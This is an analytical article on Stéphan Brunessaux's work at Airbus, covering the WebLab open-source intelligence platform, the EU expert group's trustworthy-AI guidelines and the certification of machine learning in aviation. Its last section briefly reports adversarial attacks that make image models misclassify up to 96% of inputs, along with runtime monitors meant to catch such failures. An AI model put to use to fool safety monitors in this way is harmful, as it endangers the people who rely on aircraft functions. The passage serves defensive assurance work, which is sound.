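# Stéphan Brunessaux on trustworthy AI in aerospace and defence

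## Brunessaux's career and the WebLab platform

Stéphan Brunessaux is an artificial intelligence specialist whose documented posts are at the European aerospace group Airbus and its predecessor, EADS. From 2018 to 2020 he sat on the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), whose 52 members advised the European Commission on "trustworthy AI", their term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. He also co-signed a white paper on AI in Europe's planned combat air system. Most of his published work concerns the older and narrower problem of helping analysts find relevant information in large collections of text, images and web pages.

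In 2010 Brunessaux worked at EADS Defence and Security Systems in Val-de-Reuil, Normandy, according to the address on Bondu, Brunessaux and colleagues' *Plateforme et ontologie de scénarios pour l'aide à la veille stratégique* (2010). An undated profile from the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, *Stéphan Brunessaux*, lists him as senior expert in artificial intelligence and data analytics at Airbus Defence and Space in Élancourt, west of Paris. He may not have changed employer, because EADS
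took the name of its aircraft-making subsidiary, Airbus, in 2014 and merged its defence and space businesses into Airbus Defence and Space. By October 2020 he was speaking about that division's work, as the slides of his *Artificial Intelligence @ Airbus Defence and Space* (2020) show.

### A small record on trust, a longer one on documents

dblp's *Stephan Brunessaux*, his page in a large online bibliography of computer science, lists 25 papers from 1997 to 2020, every one of them with co-authors. The earliest is about decision support for military command. Later ones deal with electronic voting, filters for harmful documents, the extraction of events from text, Twitter communities, and models of how a threat spreads across terrain. The list is incomplete, since the 2010 paper is missing from it.

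Some of this work is machine learning, in which engineers fit a program's behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. Two papers from 2015 use recurrent neural networks to read handwriting. In its entry in *Bulletin No 117* (2022) of AfIA, the French AI association, Airbus describes such methods as "exploiting correlations learnt from data" and dates its first large-scale uses of AI to intelligence work in the 1990s. From their titles, none of the 25 papers appears to be about trustworthy AI or about certification, which in aviation is an authority's formal finding that an aircraft or a part of it meets the safety rules.

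"S. Brunessaux" could mean Stéphan or Sylvie Brunessaux, so the given name needs checking on each paper. Both published from the same company, and a 2003 paper on classifying multimedia documents lists them both. The 2010 paper spells out "Stephan", without the accent.

The evidence for Brunessaux's own views varies in strength. The 2020 slides are in his own words, though he was presenting his employer's work. He co-signed the technical papers and the white paper on combat aircraft, so he presumably accepted their content, but a reader cannot tell which sentences are his. The AI HLEG's guidelines and Airbus's corporate statements are collective texts with no record of his contribution. He may have drafted a given line in the guidelines or argued against it unsuccessfully.

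### How WebLab works

Brunessaux was the second of five authors on a 2010 paper about WebLab, but it would be wrong to call it his platform. The Information Processing Control and Cognition department at EADS had been developing it for five years by then. Three of the other authors worked at LITIS, a computing laboratory near Rouen, and the first author, Emilien Bondu, gave both EADS and LITIS as affiliations. OW2, the software community that hosts the code, lists Yann Mombrun as project leader on its *WebLab* page.

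The paper is about *veille stratégique*, the continuous watch that a company or ministry keeps on public information. WebLab is software for working through open sources, meaning publicly accessible material such as websites, blogs and forums. It is also open source in the software sense, so anyone may use and change its code.

Bondu and colleagues start with the difficulties analysts face. There is far too much material to collect by hand, particularly now that so much of it is video, and organisations generally lack the bandwidth and storage to copy it all. It arrives as HTML pages, news feeds, wikis and forum threads, often without a fixed structure, and analysts need many tools to read it. Much of it is also unreliable or contradictory. Analysts often cannot tell at first how far to trust a source and have to cross-check by hand, which takes time and money. Developers also build each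 tool around a private data model, so the output of one program seldom fits the input of another. The paper does not list privacy or the legal limits on collection among these difficulties. It is about analysts' workload and making tools work together, and does not offer an early theory of trustworthy AI.

The platform has three layers:

- **WebLab Core** is the shared technical base. Its main element is a common document format written in XML, a standard for text with labelled parts, which can represent a written page, an image, a sound recording or a video.
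- **WebLab Services** are existing programs, such as a language detector, that engineers have wrapped in standard interfaces so that other software can call them over a network.
- **WebLab Applications** are what the analyst sees: a web portal made up of small panels, each of which gives access to one tool or function.

For example, a collection service, perhaps built on the site-copying program HTTrack, downloads a page from a news site as HTML. A normalisation service then converts the HTML into the common XML format, so the other services can handle it the same way whether the original was a web page or a PDF.

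Analysis services then process the document in turn. One detects the language, another may translate or summarise the text, and another picks out the names of people, places and organisations. Each adds its results to the document as semantic annotations, which are machine-readable statements such as "this document has this author" or "this word names a place". The annotations use terms from shared vocabularies, known as ontologies, so that every service uses "author" in the same sense. Finally, an indexing service files the annotated document, and the analyst finds it through a search panel and opens it in a viewing panel. A program called an enterprise service bus runs the sequence by calling each service, passing the document from one to the next and spreading the load.

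This is why an engineer can replace one component without changing the others. Suppose an organisation buys a commercial name-extractor that outperforms GATE, the open-source tool it has been using. Both can read a document in the common format and return it with annotations, and both can be called through the same interface, which WebLab calls "Analyser". Somebody has to write an adapter for the new program if none exists, but the language detector, the index and the portal stay the same. Without a common format, each pair of programs that exchange data would need its own converters, so ten programs could need up to ninety one-way converters instead of the ten adapters WebLab needs.

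The interface guarantees that components fit together, but not that they work well. A new extractor may connect without trouble and still miss half the names, leaving every later step with incomplete data. Bondu and colleagues support their technical choices with evidence about volume. They cite applications that processed several thousand web pages a day and one project that indexed several million images. This is decent evidence that the infrastructure worked, but it doesn't include error rates.

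### Scenarios as early warning

The second proposal in the 2010 paper draws on knowledge that analysts seldom write down. It aims to detect "weak signals", which Bondu and colleagues define as early signs of a change or a threat. The analyst draws a scenario, a diagram of possible situations with arrows running from cause to effect and no loops. Each situation has one of three states: happened, not happened or unknown. The analyst also attaches constraints to each situation, such as who would be involved, where, and what sort of event would count.

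In an invented example, an analyst at a manufacturer thinks that a certain country may ban exports of a metal and that a ban would lead to a shortage. She draws a box for the ban, a box for the shortage, and an arrow from the first to the second. She constrains the first box to events of the type "ban" with that country's government as the actor, and the system stores the drawing in a knowledge base. Weeks later, a news page about a ban passes through the processing chain. The analysis services tag the government and the event, another service matches those tags against the stored constraint, and the portal flags the page. The analyst reads it and, if she believes it, confirms that the ban has happened.

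The match works only if a name in the drawing and a name in the document refer to the same thing, so the constraints point to entries in public databases. These are DBpedia, which then held more than two million concepts, and GeoNames, which held about 6.5 million geographical ones. The scenario ontology had 32 classes and 46 properties on two levels. The stable level describes scenarios in general, and the extensible level holds particular types of constraint, so that engineers can add a new type without changing the drawing tool.

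None of this is machine learning. Both the knowledge in a scenario and its faults come from the person who drew it. When the system works out states by itself, it counts an effect as realised once its causes are realised. In the invented case, it could therefore report a shortage that nobody has observed, only because the analyst drew an arrow. Analysts partly guard against this by reviewing the flagged documents and validating the states by hand. I see no such guard against a threat that no one thought to draw, which is a problem for a method meant to catch surprises.

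 Bondu and colleagues name the automatic suggestion of scenarios as a topic for later work.

They also describe a six-step cycle for using scenarios. Analysts build the scenarios, use them to steer collection, run the analysis services on new documents, check the results against the constraints, receive alerts, and then read the flagged documents and update the drawings. In 2010 software handled the analysis, the checking and the alerts. People still configured the list of sources by hand and judged credibility, the task discussed at the start of the paper.

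It is not known whether the method gives useful warnings. Bondu and colleagues report no test of it, and no count of timely warnings or false alarms. Brunessaux also co-authored a 2011 follow-up by Chaignaud, Bondu and colleagues, *Scenario Model for Weak Signal Detection*. It presents a prototype, but its abstract gives no test results either.

### VIRTUOSO and the privacy question

WebLab came out of publicly funded research. It was the platform for prototypes in WebContent and in VITALAS, a project on indexing video and images at large scale. It joined OW2's code base in August 2009. OW2's *weblab* repository also holds software from AXES, a European project with tools for navigating video archives. According to OW2, WebLab remains in use as a component of a defence and security system at one large European government agency.

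VIRTUOSO, which ran from May 2010 to June 2013, is the project with the fullest public account. The project's slides, *Versatile Information Toolkit for End-Users Oriented Open-Sources Exploitation* (2015), put its budget at €11.45 million, of which the EU paid €8 million. The French research body CEA coordinated the project. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's portal for research results, describes a consortium of 16 organisations and a toolkit for border control, security and law enforcement staff. WebLab was the main part of the platform, and Thales, another defence company, supplied the decision-support layer. The partners demonstrated the result to intelligence services in London, Paris, Berlin and other capitals, and to a NATO group in Brussels.

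VIRTUOSO also included a framework for evaluating the quality of its interchangeable components. The framework ran a component on documents for which the right answers were already known, then scored its precision (the share of its finds that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct answers that it found). The consortium showed that this was feasible by testing name extractors on a standard data set from 2003. Brunessaux's connection to this work is documented in *Evaluation with the VIRTUOSO platform* (Dupont, de Chalendar and colleagues, 2011), which lists him as the last of six authors.

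Software that gathers what people publish and structures it for police and intelligence services can intrude on privacy even when every page is public. According to CORDIS, the EU had no harmonised privacy framework for this use of information. In response, the project assessed the privacy impact of the platform's functions and demonstrators. It also produced a document called "Code as code", which evaluated the demonstrations on legal and ethical grounds and recommended ways to build legal requirements into the software through privacy-enhancing technologies. The project presented both documents to its developers and to outsiders, and ran a public survey. In April 2013 it held a workshop on the ethics and law of analysing open sources, where it exchanged experiences with other EU projects.

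The assessment's effect on the code is hard to judge. The summary mentions no function that developers added, dropped or changed because of it, and the workshop took place only about two months before the project ended. The 2015 slides mention privacy and ethics only in one sentence, which states that the project had carried out a complete analysis, and in a bullet point in the conclusion. Brunessaux's documented part in VIRTUOSO is the paper on evaluation, so the privacy work is not evidence of his own views.

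## The EU expert group's guidelines, recommendations and assessment list

In June 2018 the European Commission set up the AI HLEG and asked it for ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and for advice to governments on policy and investment. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists "Stéphan Brunessaux, Airbus" among the group's members. The list identifies a chair and two vice-chairs but no other roles.

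### How 52 people agreed on a text

The Commission published a call for experts in March 2018, and *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes what followed. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group at the Commission but writes in her own name. The Commission sought a balance of gender, age and geographic origin. It wanted academics in fields such as ethics, law and computer science, and civil society bodies such as consumer organisations and trade unions. It also wanted companies, because they would have to apply the guidelines. The resulting group had 52 members from 28 countries, and 44% of the members were women. This was large for a drafting committee. Another Commission group, on digital change and labour markets, also had nine months but only nine members.

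The members met nine times in person before they adopted the guidelines. They published a draft on 18 December 2018 and took comments on it for six weeks. More than 500 people responded, and representatives of the EU's member states gave their views at a meeting in January. The revised guidelines came out on 8 April 2019.

The group's rules required it to adopt its texts by consensus and allowed a vote only if consensus failed. Any member could also refuse to sign and instead write a dissenting opinion. According to Smuha, every member signed and nobody dissented, so Brunessaux signed the guidelines as a whole. His signature doesn't commit him to each sentence, because the first page states that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in the document.

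### From three components to 131 questions

The guidelines start with an abstract definition of trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, then become more concrete. The December draft had two components, the first of which combined legal duties with ethical principles. Many commenters objected that this blurred the difference between what a company must do and what it ought to do. After a small legal task force reviewed the text, the group split that component in two. "Robust" covers both the technology and its social setting, since a system built with good intentions can still do harm by accident.

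The guidelines then set out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out what a system is for and how it reaches its results. The group drew them from fundamental rights in EU and international law. In the draft's example of this reasoning, human beings have worth simply because they are human, so they should be free to make choices about their own lives, and therefore need enough information to give or refuse consent. Members disagreed about a fifth principle in the draft, beneficence or "do good", and the group dropped it.

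From the principles the group derived seven requirements. The draft had ten. Four mergers, such as robustness with safety and privacy with data governance, brought these down to six, and the group added one on society and the environment. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises them along these lines:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone oversees the system. That person may be able to step in at each decision ("in the loop"), watch the system run and intervene ("on the loop"), or decide when and whether to use it at all ("in command").
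2. Technical robustness and safety: the system resists attack, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data, check the quality of what they use and control who has access to it.
4. Transparency: developers can trace and explain a result, and people know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
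5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and works for people with disabilities.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on society, on other living beings and on future generations.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress.

The requirements can conflict. For example, a developer who wants to check a recruitment tool for ethnic bias may need data on ethnicity, but privacy rules discourage collecting it. Commenters asked for help with such cases, and the group added a section on trade-offs. Developers may weigh one requirement against another, but some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute. If no acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form".

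The most concrete part is the pilot assessment list, whose 131 questions follow the seven requirements. The group had planned to tailor the list to four uses of AI, none of them in aviation or defence: medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling by law enforcement.

### Lethal autonomous weapons

The passage on weapons is awkward for a member whose company has a large defence business. In the draft, the group described lethal autonomous weapon systems as able to select and attack individual targets without "meaningful human control". Such control requires people to understand a weapon well enough, and have enough power over it, to answer for its use. The systems ranged from missiles capable of selective targeting to learning machines that decide whom, when and where to fight. The group feared that they could lead to an uncontrollable arms race, and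 to military settings in which people give up nearly all control and nobody deals with the risk of malfunction.

But in one sentence of the draft, the group also noted that such weapons can reduce collateral damage, for instance by sparing children. It then declared its support for a European Parliament resolution of September 2018 calling for a common, legally binding position on human control and accountability. In the April version, the group kept the fears and its support for the resolution but dropped the sentence on collateral damage.

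Brunessaux therefore signed a text that supports the Parliament's resolution, but given the warning on the first page, his signature is weak evidence that he supported it himself. The passage also has little practical force, because it lists the issue among the group's "critical concerns" without telling weapons developers what not to build.

### The dispute over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, had wanted prohibitions. He and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the two held several workshops. The red lines they proposed included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that pass themselves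 off as human.

Metzinger says that industry members then pushed to have the term removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope, as the person who made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies, including Airbus. Lobby associations brought the total to 26, half the group. By contrast, they counted four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

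The two versions of the guidelines partly support Metzinger's account. In December the group wrote that "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". By April it had removed that sentence, and in the passage on citizens' rights it wrote only that AI could negatively affect these rights and that they need safeguarding. But some of the softening had happened by the time of the public draft, in which the group already used the phrase "critical concerns" and admitted that its members could not agree on them.

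Metzinger goes too far when he says that the final document contains no non-negotiable principles, since human dignity is one. But he did lose the list of things nobody should build, and that is a real loss. Without a red line against citizen scoring, the developer of a scoring system has to decide whether it offends against dignity, and has every incentive to find that it doesn't.

It is harder to establish that industry was responsible. The evidence is the testimony of two members who lost the argument, and the group did not divide neatly between industry and academia. Bergmann came from a company. In a parallel dispute over a passage on long-term risks, such as machines that become conscious or develop their own morality, two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to walk out if the passage stayed, and it was reduced to a footnote.

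Smuha likewise observes that disagreements on the most controversial points often did not follow stakeholder lines. But her examples are artificial general intelligence (a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can) and the principle of beneficence, so she doesn't answer Metzinger on red lines. She also argues that the consensus rule kept any one group from imposing its views. I find this less reassuring than she does, because the rule also lets a bloc keep out a prohibition it dislikes by withholding consent, especially a bloc as large as half the members.

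Neither Smuha nor Klöver and Fanta mention Brunessaux in their accounts of the drafting. Airbus comes up only in the count of companies, so there is no basis for placing him on either side.

According to Times Higher Education, Metzinger also told university leaders that companies practise "ethics washing", which he described as cultivating ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best text in the world on the subject.

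Smuha replies that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, that expert groups cannot make law, and that plenty of EU law already applied to AI. She also points out that the same group later asked for new binding rules.

### The 33 recommendations

That request came in the second text, which the group published in June 2019. It contains 33 recommendations to the EU institutions and member states. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had opposed each other over the red lines, shared responsibility for drafting it. Wired-Gov's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019) lists four areas where the group thought trustworthy AI could do the most good: people and society, the private sector, the public sector, and research. The European Commission's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* describes governments as both buying such systems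 and setting standards. That matters to aerospace and defence companies, which sell a lot to governments.

Three of the proposals that Smuha describes bear on a company like Airbus:

- The group wanted a single European market for trustworthy AI, which would spare a manufacturer with customers in several countries from meeting a different set of rules in each.
- For systems that could significantly affect human lives, it asked policymakers to consider making traceability, auditability and oversight before use compulsory. Aircraft makers know this last demand well, since certification is oversight before use.
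- It called for exploring binding regulation of the "critical concerns" in the guidelines, and lethal autonomous weapons are on that list.

The group's June text went further than its April text, but the group still asked only for an exploration of binding rules on those concerns and did not call for a ban.

The Commission extended the group's mandate by a year, and in July 2020 the group published a paper on how its recommendations might work in the public sector, in healthcare, and in manufacturing together with the internet of things. Manufacturing is the closest of these to Airbus's business. The group again did not cover defence separately.

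According to the European Commission, the recommendations contributed to its White Paper on AI of February 2020, but some members of the group saw little evidence of this. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two ethicists from the group reported disappointment among many of their colleagues and complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

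### How the pilot list became ALTAI

The members had doubts about releasing the assessment list in April 2019. They had hoped to try it on real cases first but had run out of time. So they proposed that the Commission let organisations test it after publication, and the Commission agreed.

The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Registered organisations filled in a survey, a smaller number gave in-depth interviews about their sectors, and anyone could upload comments to the European AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum on AI. The group then revised the list and presented it in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). It is available as a document and a prototype web tool. It is voluntary, and the people who develop or use the system fill it in.

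One question on the assessment list in the December 2018 draft was "Have fall-back plans been defined and tested?" Suppose a company whose software spots ships in satellite images for a coastguard answers yes. This shows that somebody raised the matter, and it puts the company on record, which could matter if the software fails and an investigator asks for the test reports. It doesn't show that the plan works, because "tested" might mean fifty trials with the satellite link cut or one afternoon's discussion. The question sets no pass mark, and nobody outside the company has to look at the evidence.

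The draft also includes a question about whether developers have foreseen a "stop button" for systems that learn by themselves, and ALTAI has a version of the same question. A yes is even harder to interpret here because it omits the useful information, which is what happens in the seconds after someone presses the button. The coastguard loses some information when it switches off its ship detector, but the moment when a pilot switches off software that is helping to fly the aircraft could be the most dangerous of the flight, unless something else takes over at once.

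A "no" on the assessment list is probably more useful than a "yes", because a team has little reason to invent a gap in its own work. The list can therefore help teams find missing tests while they are still easy to add. This fits the group's warning in the draft that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes". But a company can keep embarrassing answers to itself or never start the assessment, and any assessments that companies publish will tend to make them look good.

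Metzinger's objection that trustworthy AI is "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy, also applies here. Commenters on the draft had made much the same point, and the group responded by extending the term to the people and organisations around a system. That definition is reasonable, but it also means that an organisation using ALTAI assesses its own trustworthiness. The white paper on Europe's combat air system, which Brunessaux co-signed, includes a trial of ALTAI on a military function.

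### What the AI Act took over

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its preamble cites the 2019 guidelines and repeats the seven requirements as non-binding principles. Some of them also became law for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in certain products. Developers of these systems must provide for human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security, and must check their data for bias, keep logs and give users proper instructions. The Act leaves environmental well-being largely to voluntary codes. In many cases developers still assess their own systems, as they do with ALTAI, but they must now keep the evidence, and authorities can demand to see it and impose fines.

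The Act also partly restored Metzinger's red lines. It bans social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Companies must also make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. The Act did not restore the red line on autonomous weapons, because it does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

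The exclusion depends on how a system is used, regardless of who makes it. If the invented company sold its ship detector only to a navy, the Act would not cover the detector. If the company also sold the software to a civilian coastguard, the Act would cover that version, though the duties would depend on how the coastguard used it. The high-risk requirements affect civil aircraft only indirectly, through the aviation rules that EASA applies. EASA has also drawn on the expert group's guidelines in its own work on AI.

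Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

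## The 2020 talk and the certification of machine learning in aviation

On 8 October 2020, about three months after the expert group's mandate ended, Brunessaux gave a talk at AfIA's industrial forum. He divided the AI work of Airbus Defence and Space into four fields. Computer vision extracts information from images and video. Pattern recognition finds regularities and anomalies in data such as time series. Language processing, the field closest to WebLab, covers knowledge extraction and conversational assistants. Decision making ranges from mission planning to robotics and swarms. The uses he listed included the analysis of spacecraft data and the guidance and navigation of vehicles. He did not rank the uses by risk, although a guidance error can cause the loss of a spacecraft, whereas a bad search result wastes an analyst's time.

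Another slide lists eleven committees on which Airbus had a seat, including the AI HLEG, two committees on AI in aviation (WG-114 and G-34), a working committee of the German standards body DIN, and AfIA's own industrial college. The heading refers to Airbus's representation, so the list doesn't show that Brunessaux himself sat on any of them, though other records name him as a member of the AI HLEG.

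On the same slide he gave one example of the company's involvement in certification, the KIEZ 4.0 project, described as "European Certification of AI for Aeronautics". Its German name translates roughly as "artificial intelligence, European certification under Industry 4.0 aspects". In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in AIRBUS*, his Airbus colleague Redon (2021) described the project as collaborative research on certifiable and trusted AI.

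In his conclusion, Brunessaux wrote that the division was "fully committed" to putting AI into its products and was building an "AI-driven culture", with an internal accelerator and a network of partners. The word "trust" does not appear in the text of the slides. He also did not argue there for how an authority should certify a system that has learned its behaviour, and he proposed no method, threshold or division of labour between company and inspector. He may have discussed this aloud.

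### Why a trained network is hard to certify

Aviation authorities judge software largely by how engineers developed it. Under the main standard for airborne software, ED-12C (DO-178C in the United States), engineers break down what a system must do into smaller and smaller requirements until they can trace each piece of code to one of them. If a warning must sound when an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up, an inspector can ask to see the lines of code that trigger it and the tests for them.

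Now suppose engineers use a neural network to recognise a runway in a camera image. The network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match a collection of examples. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explains why the usual checks then fail. The examples replace a written requirement for what a runway looks like, and nobody can point to the weights that implement it. Coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run, also loses its value, because every image exercises all the neurons to some degree and so a single test can score 100%.

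The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies civil aircraft in the EU, points out in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) that a neural network with fixed weights can be perfectly deterministic. Engineers cannot easily predict its output for an input that nobody has tried. People often describe this problem as randomness, which EASA considers a confusion. The European standards body EUROCAE, for example, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems on *WG-114*, its page about the aviation committee. EASA's description is more useful because it identifies the missing evidence, which is evidence of how the network behaves on untried inputs.

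Testing alone would take about three billion failure-free flight hours to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails at most once in a billion hours, the usual order of magnitude allowed for failures that could destroy an airliner. This calculation is an illustration and does not come from Brunessaux. If failures occur at a constant rate of exactly one per billion hours, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−T/1,000,000,000). For 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse, that chance must fall to 5%, which happens when T is a billion times the natural logarithm of 20, or about three billion hours.

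A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to complete the test. A single failure would lengthen it, and retraining the network would mean starting over.

Ordinary software could not pass such a test either. Authorities accept it because tracing the code back to its requirements gives them another reason for confidence, but a trained network lacks that traceability.

### EASA's roadmap and its levels of AI

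EASA set up a task force on AI in October 2018 and published its first AI roadmap in February 2020. The trade news outlet AIN reported at the time that the agency based its approach on the AI HLEG's seven requirements, and that the Commission had invited regulators such as EASA to assess how the group's guidelines worked in practice. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA again adopted the group's approach "from an aviation perspective".

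EASA drew on the AI HLEG mainly for its framework of seven requirements. The AI HLEG did not explain how a manufacturer would prove to an inspector that a system meets them, so EASA had to work that out. The committee's influence on aviation rules is documented, but Brunessaux was one of its 52 members.

EASA classifies systems by how much they leave to the human user. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described four levels:

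- **Level 0:** the system gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** it assists a person who is taking in information or making a decision.
- **Level 2:** it makes decisions or acts automatically while a person oversees it.
- **Level 3:** it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit aid from Kairós Aeroespacial, appears to be a Level 1 system. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the aid helps crews compare options and notice what they are unsure of, while the pilot makes the decision.

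The agency has set out its technical expectations in a series of concept papers. The first, in December 2021, covered Level 1, and the second, in March 2024, extended the guidance to Level 2. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of the third, which adds guidance on Level 3, on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and on symbolic AI (in which people write the rules). Comments closed on 12 August.

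These papers are guidance, not law. EASA applies them to individual projects through "special conditions", requirements it attaches to a product when the existing rules don't fit. It published the first one for machine learning in April 2022, and by 2023 Level 1 systems for general aviation (mostly small private aircraft) were going through certification.

### The W-shaped process

The central idea in the concept papers is "learning assurance". Developers must show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model performs well enough on inputs it has not seen. They now trace requirements to data instead of to code.

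Engineers traditionally draw development as a V. The left side descends from the requirements for the whole system to the code, and the right side climbs back up through the tests. Machine learning adds a second V, which makes a W. For the runway detector, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The engineers state what the detector must do and define its operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work. They might choose paved runways, in daylight, without snow.
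2. They collect and label images that cover those conditions, record where the images came from, and set some aside for the final test.
3. They train the network and measure its errors on the images they set aside, including images with added noise. EASA also wants a numerical bound on how much worse the network could do on new data.
4. They freeze the model, which then stops learning.
5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, which is much less powerful than the machines used for training. Here the existing software and hardware standards apply again.
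6. They check that the converted model still behaves like the trained one. As Bezzecchi and colleagues note, this is only possible after integration, because no separate test of the software or the hardware would reveal a difference.
7. They test the complete system against the original requirements.

The weak point is the definition of the domain. If nobody thinks of low sun on a wet runway, such images may be missing from both the training set and the test set, and the detector will pass. WebLab's scenarios had the same problem with threats that no analyst had drawn. EASA acknowledges that the domain is hard to capture when the input is as complex as an image. It also managed MLEAP, a two-year research project in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis looked for concrete ways to demonstrate learning assurance.

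### The first standard and its limits

Manufacturers also need an agreed standard so that they do not have to renegotiate the evidence for each product. The joint committee WG-114/G-34, which EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE created in 2019, is responsible for developing one. Sandrine Serres, an Airbus engineer, chairs the European side with Fateh Kaakai of Thales. The committee planned to publish its first report within six months, but it took nearly two years. The report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviewed where existing standards fail to accommodate machine learning.

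The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Aviation engineers grade components from A down through B, C and D as the consequences of an error become milder. At level A, an error could contribute to a catastrophic failure, which may happen only once in a billion hours. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition of the standard will cover only C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A or B.

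EASA has set similar limits. For now it accepts no machine learning at levels A and B, and at the lower levels it accepts only offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before it enters service. The committee has also moved reinforcement learning to a separate report on the gaps in ED-324, due in June 2027. Starting with offline supervised learning is sensible because inspectors can score the model against the labels, and the model does not keep learning after they examine it. However, the standard will not help anyone certify software that adapts in flight.

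The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a more basic objection, which is that the committee has concentrated on how developers work and paid too little attention to the finished model. It wants measurements of the model, such as its expected error, the confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The FAA has a point, since a team can follow every step of a process and still produce a poor network. But for sufficiently rare failures, measurement alone would again require the three billion hours, so at the higher levels an authority would need evidence about both the process and the model.

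Meanwhile, the FAA is proceeding case by case. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, take this as proof that existing processes can accommodate machine learning. But this was an easy case, because the function is at level D and a pilot can ignore the advice.

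ED-324 is late. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, according to the slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It released a mature draft for comment that summer and received very many replies. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the target as the third quarter of 2026. In late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

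The delay matters because EASA is writing binding rules at the same time, partly to bring the AI Act's requirements into aviation law. Its first proposal, published on 10 November 2025, refers to the draft of ED-324 and contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), but had not published it by September.

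### Redon on trust at the level of the system

Romaric Redon, then Airbus's head advisor on AI, spoke at the same French forum a year after Brunessaux. His slides contain much of what is missing from Brunessaux's. He ranked uses of AI by how critical they are, from searching engineering documents up to assisting pilots, and stated that "TRUST is ensured at System level". Brunessaux's 2020 slides don't show whether he shared this principle.

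Changing the numbers in the earlier calculation shows why this approach is appealing. Suppose the runway detector may fail at most once in 100,000 hours. Testers then need about 300,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred test rigs could complete in four months. If the aircraft has a second, independent way of finding the runway that fails just as rarely, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

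The argument holds only if the failures are independent. Redon asked whether two different models trained on the same data are different enough, and left the question open. For the runway detector, they probably are not. If the training data doesn't include low sun on a wet runway, both models may fail on the same approach, and multiplying their failure rates gives a meaningless number. It would be better to pair the detector with a radio landing signal, which glare does not affect.

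Redon also proposed monitors that run alongside the network. One would check that the aircraft is within the operational design domain, another that the input resembles the training data, and others would check for attacks or inconsistent outputs. He recognised that a monitor that rejects too many good images takes the function away from the crew, possibly when they most need it.

His figures on deliberate attacks show why he did not want to rely on the network alone. Attackers could make a model misclassify up to 96% of its inputs with changes too small for a person to see. Training on attacked images reduced their success rate to 34%, which is still far too high for a safety function. These figures concern an adversary who can alter the image, so they are of little use for judging how a model handles rain or glare, for which he listed separate tests.

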